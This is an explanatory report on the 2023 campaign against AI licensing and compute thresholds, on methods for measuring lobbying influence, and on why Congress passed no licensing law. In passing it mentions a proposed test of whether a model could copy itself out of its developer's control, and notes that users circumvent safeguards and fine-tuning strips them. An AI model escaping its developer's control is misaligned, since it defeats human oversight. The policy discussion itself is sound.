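# What the 2023 open-source AI campaign achieved in US, EU and UK policy

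## The 2023 licensing proposals and the open-source campaign against them

The 2023 open-source AI campaign was an effort by companies, investors, non-profits and academics, with no single leadership, to keep new AI laws from burdening people who publish AI models for others to download. Its members wrote open letters, testified to legislators and met officials, mostly in the United States and the European Union and less often in Britain. They argued mainly against frontier licensing, which would require developers to get government permission to train or release the most capable models, and against legal duties that would begin once a developer had used a given amount of computing power. Both ideas gained support in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

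### Weights, compute and release

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train the model by running it on large amounts of data and adjusting the weights until its output follows the patterns in the data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and can also train it further on other data ("fine-tuning") for a fraction of the original cost. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's weights on servers it controls, so users can't run or fine-tune the model themselves.

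An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever its licence says. "Open-source" is a stricter term, which the Open Source Initiative's *Open letter* briefly defines as technology that is free to use, inspect, adapt and share. BLOOM, a multilingual model, is open-weight but not open-source, because anyone can download its weights but its licence forbids certain uses. More than 1,200 researchers took part in the project that built it, according to EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. Few people in 2023 distinguished between the two terms. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the white paper with the fullest case for licences, used "open-source" for any model freely available online, and campaigners often used the term just as loosely.

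Regulators also wanted a way to identify the most capable models before anyone had tested them. The obvious candidate was training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which legal duties apply. In a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 FLOP as a possible threshold, perhaps more than anyone had then used to train one model.

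For a sense of scale, take Falcon, one of the strongest open models of mid-2023. Its developers used 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days, according to Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. An A100 can do at most about 3.1 × 10^14 of the relevant operations per second, which puts a ceiling on the whole run:

384 chips × 60 days × 86,400 seconds × 3.1 × 10^14 ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

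That is less than a hundredth of 10^26. But compute is only a proxy for capability. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that better data or algorithms can produce a stronger model from the same amount of compute.

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible because the weights are a file that anyone who has it can copy. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and let researchers apply for the weights. Within a week users had posted them on several websites, against Meta's terms. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted service can repair the service or switch it off. If the weights are already out, the company can publish a corrected version, but the old copies still work, and anyone who has one can remove any safeguards with further training.

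### The case for licences

The best-known request for licensing came from OpenAI, which keeps its leading models closed. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar case soon afterwards. By September, two senators had proposed a bipartisan framework that included licences for models at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, according to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023).

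Anderljung and colleagues, 24 authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks, gave the clearest reasoning for these requests. They started from the fact that developers can train a model without knowing everything it has learned. A developer may find out only after launch that a model helps people design weapons or break into computers. Safeguards in a deployed model are unreliable because determined users keep finding ways around them. A capability also spreads fast once somebody publishes, steals or reproduces the model. Training a leading model then cost tens of millions of dollars, but running it cost very little, so far more people could misuse one than could build one.

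If all of that is true, punishing a developer afterwards comes too late, so the check has to happen before release. The paper therefore suggested requiring a licence to deploy a model, and possibly another to train one, as in aviation, drug manufacturing and banking. On open release, it drew an analogy with security researchers, who don't disclose a software flaw until the vendor has a patch.

They qualified this heavily, writing that licences for the models of 2023 might be excessive, that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and that open release is in general an important public good. Others were blunter. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, wanted government to be able to say that sufficiently large and capable models "can't be freely shared around the world".

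### Why open developers expected a licence to shut them out

Anderljung and colleagues had thanked Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, for feedback on their work, but he published a rebuttal that same month. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee it will never do harm. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee can therefore approve only a narrow service that keeps the model's weights private. On this view, a safety licence rules out open release even if its text never mentions it. The few companies with full access would pull further ahead, and a licensing board would decide who could compete with them. This is the fear of regulatory capture, in which regulation ends up serving the firms it should restrain or shutting out their rivals.

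Howard wanted governments to regulate uses instead. He argued that a model sitting on a disk does nothing, so developing one cannot be a harmful act. Anderljung and colleagues' counterargument was that thieves can take a model before launch, and that companies use models internally long before the public does. A stolen model still has to be used before it hurts anyone, but the user may be a criminal or hostile state that rules on use will not restrain. Howard's fallback was to protect the targets, for example by securing machines that print DNA. He admitted this would be a big job, though a smaller one than restricting all the world's computers.

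Kapoor and Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, doubted that governments could enforce licences, because malicious developers would not apply for them. To catch these developers, governments would have to monitor data centres, and expand this monitoring as training got cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold. A threshold would delay the problem by a few years at most. They also expected that if thousands of applications ran on the same few licensed models, one security flaw would expose them all.

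People with no interest in running a licensed business also objected on practical grounds. LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* pointed out that once a model is released, strangers with no formal relationship to its developer can modify it. LAION is a German non-profit that publishes training data and models. EleutherAI, a research lab, worked for nearly three years as a volunteer group without legal form. Projects like these have no compliance department. They seldom own the computers they train on, so they cannot report the energy use. Their contributors may know each other only by username, and it is hard to say who would hold the licence.

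LAION and EleutherAI made these points about the EU's draft AI Act, which contained no such licence, so the points apply to licensing only by extension. A licence with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not have affected volunteer projects in 2023. The Falcon figures show that even a well-funded open model was far below that threshold. Companies of Meta's size were more likely to be affected. Small developers still had reason to worry, because many of them adapt models that richer developers have trained and released for free, and because a legislature can later lower the threshold.

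### Companies and investors

Meta was the largest company on the open-source side. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Senate intelligence committee in September 2023 that sharing models openly would make them safer and let an industry grow around a common standard. He also conceded that not every model can or should be open (LeCun 2023, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*).

Before the dispute, IBM already supported what it called "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, such as credit decisions or policing, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Montgomery (2023), IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, argued for this at the same Senate hearing where Altman asked for a licensing agency. IBM later opposed licences outright, writing in a statement carried by IT-Online that they would be "a serious blow to open innovation".

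Mistral, a Paris start-up, released its first model in the autumn of 2023. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared models to programming languages, noting that lawmakers ban malware but not the C language in which people write it (reproduced in Willison, 2023). Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reported his view that responsibility for safety lies with those who build applications on a model.

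The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was, by its own account, late to join the policy debate. Its partners signed a letter to President Biden about his October 2023 executive order on AI, parts of which co-founder Ben Horowitz called regulatory capture. "Shame on us for not being in the conversation enough in the first round," Horowitz told Axios in February 2024. His admission suggests that investors did not run a well-organized lobbying campaign throughout 2023.

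IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023 as an organisation for this wing of the campaign. It had more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including AMD, Hugging Face, NASA and several universities. Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were absent. The Alliance's programme was mostly technical work on benchmarks, hardware and open models, but it also promised material for policymakers on "precision regulation", IBM's phrase.

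### Non-profits and academics

The other wing was active early in Europe. LAION sent its letter to the European Parliament on 28 April 2023, according to its *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023). In July it joined EleutherAI, Creative Commons (which writes widely used copyright licences), the European group Open Future, GitHub and Hugging Face in a position paper on the AI Act.

GitHub and Hugging Face, both companies, do not fit this division well. Both run websites where other people publish code and models; Hugging Face alone hosted over 250,000 models by then. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, whose president had backed licences that spring. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also made the case for open-source AI at a House hearing where Matheny was another witness. VentureBeat covered Delangue's testimony in *Hugging Face CEO tells US House open source AI is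 extremely aligned*.

The two wings both signed the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published on 31 October 2023, the day before Britain opened its AI Safety Summit. It eventually collected 1,821 signatures. The signers included LeCun, Mensch and a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as well as critics of large technology companies such as Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League. The statement called openness "an antidote, not a poison", acknowledged that signers disagreed over how to manage and release open models, and did not call for any particular law.

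### Where their aims differed

The campaign's members opposed licensing but agreed on little else. Sixteen days after their article against licensing, Narayanan and Kapoor published "Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports". In its submission to a Senate forum, Mozilla called for binding rules with privacy, openness and transparency as core principles. LeCun welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements and on standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Mensch, by contrast, saw nothing in the behaviour of language models that justified changing the rules. The computer scientist and investor Andrew Ng also wanted the law to cover only applications. In *Keep Open Source Free!*, Ng (2023) objected to the AI Act's "onerous reporting requirements" for companies that develop foundation models, the broad models that others build on.

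A second objection, raised by EleutherAI, was that the European Parliament's draft put the same burden on Google, a non-profit lab and a hobbyist. EleutherAI agreed with much of the draft, including its emphasis on documentation. But it had recently released Pythia, a set of research models with snapshots saved throughout training, and it said the draft would require separate testing and paperwork for each of more than 5,000 variants, as if each were a commercial product.

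The July paper proposed a two-level system. Every foundation model put into service or on the market would carry basic duties on transparency, data governance, documentation and risk assessment. Heavier duties would apply only to models that were commercially deployed or passed some threshold. The non-profit wing was therefore asking the EU for a threshold, though not necessarily one measured in FLOP, a few months before Horowitz told the US government that a FLOP threshold was too hard to enforce. A rule that exempted EleutherAI from the heavier duties but applied them to Google would probably have applied them to Meta as well.

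Members also disagreed about liability. IBM wanted companies that create or deploy AI to be held responsible for the harm it causes. Mensch assigned responsibility for safety to those further down the supply chain. Open-source software licences usually disclaim all liability.

### What the campaign asked for

The campaign had no common list of demands. Some of the demands below came from only one wing, and a few contradict each other. The American demands continue into early 2024, when Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, urged "great caution" over any regulation of publishing open models. Britain drew much less attention. The clearest British demand came on 1 November 2023, when the country's technology trade association, techUK (2023), published an article on its website that opposed licensing regimes that exempt developers from liability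 and supported an open AI ecosystem.

| Place | Demand | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No government licence to develop or release AI models | IBM (in IT-Online), Howard, Kapoor and Narayanan |
| United States | Regulate uses of AI, not the development of models | IBM (Montgomery), Howard, Ng |
| United States | No reporting duties that depend on a FLOP threshold | Andreessen Horowitz (in Axios) |
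| United States | Great caution before regulating the publication of open models | Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology |
| United States | Compulsory transparency reports from generative AI companies | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| European Union | No duties for developing open-source components together or posting them in public repositories | July 2023 coalition (EleutherAI) |
| European Union | Basic duties for all foundation models, heavier ones only for commercial models or those above a threshold | July 2023 coalition (EleutherAI) |
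| European Union | Exempt open-source models, where appropriate, from rules meant for closed services | LAION |
| European Union | A research exemption that permits limited testing in real-world conditions | July 2023 coalition (EleutherAI) |
| European Union | No rules on foundation models as such, only on their uses | Mistral (in Willison), Ng |
| European Union | Public supercomputers for research on open models | LAION |
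| United Kingdom | No licensing regime that shields developers from liability; support for an open AI ecosystem | Article published by techUK |

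## How to tell whether a campaign caused a policy result

In 2023 IBM, Jeremy Howard and others asked the United States not to license AI developers, and Congress never passed a licensing law. This does not prove that they caused the outcome, because Congress might have done nothing anyway. Political scientists who study lobbying have faced this problem for decades. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, Dür (2008) adopted a definition of influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants from a decision and the decision itself. He described three ways of measuring it, each prone to different errors.

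### Preference attainment

The simplest method is to compare what a group asked for with what it got. Political scientists call this preference attainment, and Vannoni reports in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models* that the field has converged on it. Its main advantage is that researchers don't need to know how the influence happened. A secret meeting, a press campaign or a government's fear that a company will invest elsewhere should all show up in the result if they had any effect. Researchers can also apply the method to many decisions at once.

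This method gives a group credit for things that would have happened without it, so Dür expects it to overstate influence. It can also understate influence, since a group that lost may have prevented something worse. Counting wins can mislead too, because a group that gets one demand in five may have got the only one it cared about. The members of the 2023 campaign also wanted different things. Mozilla asked for binding transparency rules, while Andrew Ng objected to reporting requirements, so a single score for the whole campaign would mean little.

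Another complication is the reversion point, the policy that stays in force if nobody agrees on a new one. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) shows that estimates of a group's success depend on whether the researcher accounts for the reversion point. In the United States and Britain it was no licensing law, so opponents of licences would get what they wanted if legislators did nothing. By contrast, someone has to write an exemption into an EU law.

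### Influence as participants report it

Researchers can also survey the groups themselves, their rivals or expert observers about who had influence, and they call the result "attributed influence". Such surveys are cheap and can in principle cover every channel of influence, but they measure reputation. Lobbyists may exaggerate their power to impress their members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Dür notes that in EU trade policy, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists complain about each other's power.

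Historians' judgements have a similar weakness. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) tallied the significant US policy changes in which policy historians reported interest-group influence. The historians often credited advocacy groups, although businesses and trade associations are far more numerous. Advocacy groups may be more effective, or historians may find public campaigns easier to see. Ben Horowitz's remark that his firm had not been "in the conversation enough" is also a self-report, and he may have made it partly to argue for lobbying harder.

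### Process tracing

In process tracing, a researcher follows one decision step by step to see whether a chain of events connects the lobbying to the result. Dür's example is Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of company heads, and the Single European Act of the 1980s. Cowles argued that the group had influence, citing its access to leaders, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions and the timing of both.

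Methodologists grade such evidence by how much it settles. Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, describes a scheme of four tests, which apply to lobbying roughly as follows:

- **Straw in the wind:** a lobbyist met an official shortly before the decision. This slightly favours influence, but officials meet many people.
- **Hoop test:** the group asked for a clause before the clause appeared in a draft. If it asked only afterwards, it did not originate the clause. If it asked first, the claim merely survives.
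- **Smoking gun:** an official's email forwards the group's text with an instruction to insert it. Few other explanations fit, though a second group may have pushed for the same thing.
- **Doubly decisive:** the evidence confirms one explanation and rules out the rest. According to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, evaluators rarely have evidence this good.

The scheme draws informally on Bayes' rule, which for this purpose is:

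odds of influence after seeing the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the group had influence) / P(evidence if it had none)

A piece of evidence is therefore strong only if it would be unlikely in a world where the lobbying made no difference.

Dür expects process tracing to understate influence, since a researcher who finds no record of a private conversation may conclude that none took place. The method also lacks a standard for judging how much influence a group had. For example, an oil companies' forum strongly opposed an EU compensation fund for oil spills and blocked it, yet a researcher who studied the case judged the forum not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür recommends combining methods so that their biases offset each other, but warns that the results may then disagree.

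### The counterfactual formula

Even a well-documented chain of events leaves open how much the campaign mattered. One way to put a number on it is to ask how much less likely the result would have been without the campaign:

share due to the campaign = 1 − P(result without the campaign) / P(result with the campaign)

P(result with the campaign) is the chance of the result given the campaign as it took place, judged as if the outcome were still unknown. It can be less than 1 even though the result happened, because the same lobbying might have failed with a different committee chair. P(result without the campaign) is the chance of the same result if there had been no campaign and the other causes had stayed the same. The share is 0 if the two probabilities are equal, 1 if the result was impossible without the campaign, and negative if the campaign made the result less likely.

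Epidemiologists use the same expression to estimate what fraction of lung cancers among smokers is due to smoking. They can count cases among smokers and non-smokers and correct for other differences between the groups. Nobody can observe a 2023 without the campaign, so a researcher has to estimate P(result without the campaign). The researcher can base the estimate on what legislators intended before the campaign began, how similar proposals fared when nobody organised against them, and how strong the other causes were. Informed people will disagree about the number, so a range is more honest than a single figure.

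The shares for different causes need not add up to 1. If a result required both a campaign and a deadlocked legislature, each gets a share of 1. If either alone would have been enough, each gets a share of 0, because the other would still have produced the result. The shares also depend on how the result is defined. A campaign may have had almost no effect on whether a legislature passed an AI law but a large effect on one clause of that law.

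### What public comments change

Much of the statistical research on influence concerns public comments in the United States. Before issuing a rule, a federal agency generally has to publish a proposal, accept written comments from anyone and consider them. The public file for each proposal is called a docket. Agencies also open dockets just to gather information, as the Commerce Department did in 2024, when it received 332 comments on open model weights.

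Studies disagree about whether business commenters have disproportionate influence on rules. The earliest studies found little sign that they do, according to the review in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) later analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments, and found that business commenters influenced final rules while other commenters did not.

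Agencies also acknowledge many comments without acting on them. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, and Tran and colleagues report his finding that roughly two-thirds of the times agencies cited a comment, they did not change the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. Frequent citations of Meta or Mozilla in a government report are therefore weak evidence that either changed its conclusions.

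Agencies are more likely to grant small requests than large ones. Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* reports that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. Requests to clarify language succeeded more than half the time, but substantive requests did so much less often. Mass letter-writing is less successful. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?* compared requests with rule changes on five points, such as which substances a rule covered and when it took effect. The requests matched the changes on all five points in 19 percent of comments and on none in 54 percent.

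Even a match may be a coincidence, because agencies rewrite so much. Leahey gives the scale in the title of his paper, *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, split 36 rulemakings by the Environmental Protection Agency into separate obligations and matched them with 70,075 comments. The agency revised 69.0 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, against 51.5 percent of the others. But most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed. Within a single rulemaking, the link between comments and revisions was weaker and could have been due to chance.

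### Who supplies evidence on AI

Tran and colleagues studied the sources that commenters cite when they write to regulators about AI. They searched federal notices for terms including "Open Model Weights" and kept 40 dockets from 10 agencies that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response. Those dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, mass mailings and material without usable text, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources cited in each comment, then used a statistical model to compare types of commenter, adjusting for comment length and for repeated comments by the same organisation.

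Businesses cited about four sources in a comment of typical length. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.40 times as many sources as businesses did, civil-society groups 2.32 times as many and trade associations 1.67 times as many. Universities' lead was largest for research articles, which they cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Thirty-eight organisations of several types, about a third of them civil-society groups, made 55 percent of all self-citations.

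The study tested a theory of regulatory capture in which companies overwhelm officials with technical information. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone serve this purpose. They measured what regulators received but not what regulators did with it, partly because many of the dockets have not produced a regulation. They also did not examine how commenters used each source. Their extraction method made some errors, and one of their main regressions lists 26 dockets instead of 40. The gap between businesses and trade associations could have an innocent explanation, since a company can leave the legal argument to the association that represents it. A company with good access to officials may also not need to cite sources in its comments.

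### Influence outside the comment file

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) studied that access through 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. It defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, so neither successful lobbying nor bad policy is enough alone. The experts most often named agenda-setting as a way companies influence policy (15 interviews), meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider. Next were direct advocacy such as private meetings and dinners (13), funding of academics (10) and control over what information companies release (9). Their examples of agenda-setting included claims that regulation would lose an AI race with China, that open source drives economic growth, and that governments should regulate uses instead of models.

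The 2023 campaign made those last two arguments, and its members had themselves warned of capture, fearing strict rules that would protect incumbents. Most of the interviewees worried about the opposite, that companies would obtain weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. Wei and colleagues question whether some companies' accusations of capture are sincere, and their examples include statements by Andreessen Horowitz and Yann LeCun. Still, most interviewees did not think that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The interviews also rely on the attributed influence method and share its weaknesses, and the sample excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

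Counts of lobbying activity are easier to get. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that industry employed 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023 and accounted for 77 percent of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year. These figures show access, but Dür warns against inferring influence from activity. Groups sometimes lobby for reasons other than influence, such as attracting new members or satisfying existing ones, and they may lobby little when officials have already adopted what they want. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found 249 instances of what they classify as capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, most often attempts to shape public debate or get around existing law. They say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

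### Strong evidence and where to find it

A change to a draft after a meeting is useful initial evidence that the meeting influenced it. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee studied more than 1,500 regulations that the White House budget office reviewed before publication. Lobbying during the review was associated with changes to the text, and changes were more likely when only business groups lobbied. Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* explains that a database of the review office's meetings made the study possible. For a single draft, the evidence of influence is much stronger if the change matches a specific request, officials had not already planned it and nobody else had asked for it.

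Shared wording is better evidence, because two people seldom come up with the same unusual phrase independently. The researcher still has to check that the group did not take the phrase from an earlier official draft. An official who admits that a lobbyist changed the text is more believable than a lobbyist who takes the credit, because officials like to say that they decided freely.

The available records differ by place:

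| Place | Useful public records | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Lobbyists' quarterly reports, comments to agencies, hearing transcripts, log of regulatory review meetings | Lobbying reports omit the client's position and the names of officials; the meeting log does not cover the drafting of executive orders |
| European Union | Senior Commission officials' meetings with lobbyists, each institution's successive drafts | Lobbying of national governments; closed final negotiations between the institutions |
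| United Kingdom | Ministers' quarterly lists of outside meetings, consultation papers and government responses | Lists describe each meeting in a few words; the statutory lobbying register leaves out companies' own staff |
| California | Every amended version of a bill, committee analyses that list supporters and opponents, lobbying reports | Private talks with legislators and the governor's office |

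Drafts are most useful in the EU and California, where legislators published successive versions. Congress and the British government produced no law, so there is no final text to compare with anyone's demands. A researcher instead has to find a bill that stalled or a plan that ministers dropped, then establish who wanted it stopped and whether it had the votes to pass.

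## Why Congress passed no licensing law

The closest Congress came to a licensing law in 2023 was a five-paragraph outline by Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. They published it in September 2023, four months after OpenAI's chief executive had asked their subcommittee for a licensing requirement. They did not turn it into a licensing bill before that Congress ended in January 2025. Because the 2023 campaign never had to defeat a bill from them, its effect on the outcome is hard to measure.

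### Altman's request

Sam Altman testified to Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he proposed licences and tests for models "above a threshold of capabilities", a narrower plan than the headlines suggested. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific rules, Altman named a licensing agency, tests for dangerous capabilities and audits by independent experts. One test would check whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's control.

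Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman where the law should draw the line. Altman answered that the easiest measure would be training compute, with a threshold that officials could raise or lower. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He said developers of less capable models, including "our open-source community", could continue under different rules. He later told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, but that smaller and open projects would still have to "comply with things" because a small model can also do great harm.

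Altman proposed exempting less capable models from licensing, whether they were open or closed. A company that wanted to publish the weights of a more capable model would still have needed a licence. The exemption would have protected most open developers at first, but it would have done little to reassure Meta.

Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were meant for later systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do), not for existing models.

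By then the subcommittee had already heard from Stability AI, which published the weights of its image generators. The subcommittee's record includes a letter from the company dated 13 May. Altman may have known of open developers' arguments, but he also had his own reason to make the offer, since a rule that spared small projects would be easier to pass.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

The senators went further than Altman had asked. Their proposal, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would have required licences for "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)", even though GPT-4 was already on sale, and for models with high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Developers would have had to register with an independent oversight body and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful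 incidents. The body could have audited applicants and might have shared its enforcement powers with state attorneys general.

Blumenthal and Hawley did not mention open models. They included no compute threshold or research exemption, and they wrote of "companies", which left it unclear whether the rules would cover a university or a volunteer group. They also proposed that Congress use export controls to limit the transfer of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries. Anyone in those countries can download a publicly released model, so a strict version of that rule could have stopped open releases even without a licensing system.

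Hawley's influence on the framework is easy to see. At the May hearing, he had doubted that a new agency would work, because agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead. The framework lets private individuals sue and has strict conflict-of-interest rules, which the senators explain as a guard against capture. It leaves out Altman's exemption for less capable models, but would have made developers disclose essential information about training data, limitations and safety, which overlaps with the documentation Hugging Face had recommended to a House committee in June.

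Many people expected a bill to follow. Blumenthal hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, noted news reports that the framework would become a bill. Its executive director had told a House committee in June that the government might need a new body "to license AI software". The subcommittee was still gathering testimony on 17 September 2024, when it heard from former employees of OpenAI and Google, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2024), *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*.

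### The plans of 2024

The Senate's leaders meanwhile followed a separate process. Blumenthal and Hawley held a hearing on their framework on 12 September 2023, and the next day the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a series of closed-door meetings with technology executives and others, as the law firm Kramer Levin reported. Schumer and three other senators ran these "AI Insight Forums" as the Senate AI Working Group. They held nine that autumn, on subjects from elections to the workforce, and published their conclusions in May 2024 as a "roadmap" for the Senate's committees.

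Mitt Romney, a Republican, had published a different plan in April 2024 with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King. It covered only extreme risks, meaning biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. In the House, a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu reported in December 2024.

| Date | Proposal | Licences | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman's testimony | Required above a capability threshold | Lighter rules below the threshold |
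| September 2023 | Blumenthal-Hawley framework | Required for models like GPT-4 and for high-risk uses | No mention |
| April 2024 | Romney framework | Required before release for certain models above 10^26 FLOP, judged only on extreme risks | A low-risk model could get a licence that permits open release |
| May 2024 | Senate roadmap | No licences; committees should work out when to require testing before release | Committees should study how open and closed releases differ |
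| December 2024 | House task force report | No general licence; existing agencies should regulate AI in their own sectors | Limited evidence for restrictions; government should keep monitoring the risks |

These proposals became steadily friendlier to open developers. Romney's group was the only one after 2023 to keep a licensing requirement, and it set the threshold at a level that few if any existing models had reached. On 19 December 2024, the group and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced a bill to create a Commerce Department office that could stop the release of a model with inadequate safeguards. The bill lapsed without a vote when that Congress ended two weeks later.

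### What the campaign told Congress

Clement Delangue testified for Hugging Face to the House Science Committee on 22 June 2023. In *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023), he argued that open models let outsiders audit a system and develop safeguards for it. He gave the example of University of Maryland researchers, who had used a model released by Meta to study watermarks, hidden patterns that mark text as machine-made. He also cited a Stanford study that scored model providers on compliance with the draft EU AI Act. BigScience, the open project behind BLOOM, was the only provider to score above 75 percent, while several closed developers, including Anthropic, scored under 25 percent.

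He conceded that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors". He asked Congress for thorough documentation of models, public computing resources for researchers and more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes voluntary guidance on AI risk. He did not mention government licences in his written testimony, although Altman had asked for them five weeks earlier, so the testimony is weak evidence that Hugging Face helped to stop them.

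Lieu, who later co-chaired the House task force, questioned Delangue at that hearing. According to the record published by the U.S. House of Representatives, Lieu was unsure how companies would make money if they gave their models away, and he credited America's lead partly to its intellectual property laws. Eighteen months later, his task force found little reason to restrict open models. Lieu's doubts in 2023 were about business models, and he had already told Delangue that he was fine with open research, so the finding need not mean that he changed his mind.

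Meta's Yann LeCun appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee a week after the hearing on the licensing framework. The chairman, Mark Warner, warned in his opening statement that publishing the weights of a highly capable model helps foreign governments as well as start-ups and hobbyists. LeCun replied that the internet had grown on openly shared technology, according to the committee's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Warner's committee oversees the intelligence agencies and would not have written a licensing law, so its members had limited power over the question.

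Andreessen Horowitz had more direct access to the Senate's leaders. Marc Andreessen, who founded the firm with Ben Horowitz, gave a statement to Schumer's forum on innovation in October 2023. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, attacked "AI doomerism" in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), submitted to the December forum on risk, and warned that alarm without evidence would produce misguided regulation. Horowitz later regretted that the firm had stayed out of the conversation, but that is only partly accurate, since its partners contributed to two of the nine forums.

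### The "black box" claim

Andreessen claimed in his statement that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem. Safety advocates often call AI models black boxes because developers can read every weight in a model and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. This bears directly on the case for licences because, if nobody can explain a model's behaviour, a developer can't rule out dangerous abilities by inspecting it, and outside testing before release becomes more attractive.

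AI developers still did not fully understand how their systems worked. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman in May, had told senators that even the makers of these systems "don't entirely understand how they work". The best evidence for Andreessen's side came from Anthropic that October. Its researchers took a very small language model and broke the activity of one layer, with 512 artificial neurons, into more than 4,000 patterns, many of which a person could recognise, such as text in Arabic or strings of DNA. This was progress, but commercial models were vastly larger, and recognising a pattern explains much less than a whole answer. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still wrote that developers did not understand how their own systems work.

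Delangue had made a more modest version of the argument in June, that publishing the weights lets more people study a model. That is true, and much academic work on explaining models depends on it. But open weights make the problem easier to work on without solving it.

The claim doesn't seem to have persuaded the senators who hosted the forum. In their roadmap, published seven months later, they still asked whether companies with black-box systems were obeying existing law.

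### Other reasons a licensing law failed

Most bills die whether or not anyone campaigns against them. In the Congress of 2023 and 2024, members introduced more than 16,000 bills and joint resolutions, of which 274, or under 2 percent, became law. Dick Durbin, the chairman of the full Judiciary Committee, told Altman's hearing that the Senate's purpose was to "slow things down". Congress had also failed to legislate where open-source AI was not at issue. Senator Chris Coons pointed out that it had not passed a data privacy law even though industry was asking for one.

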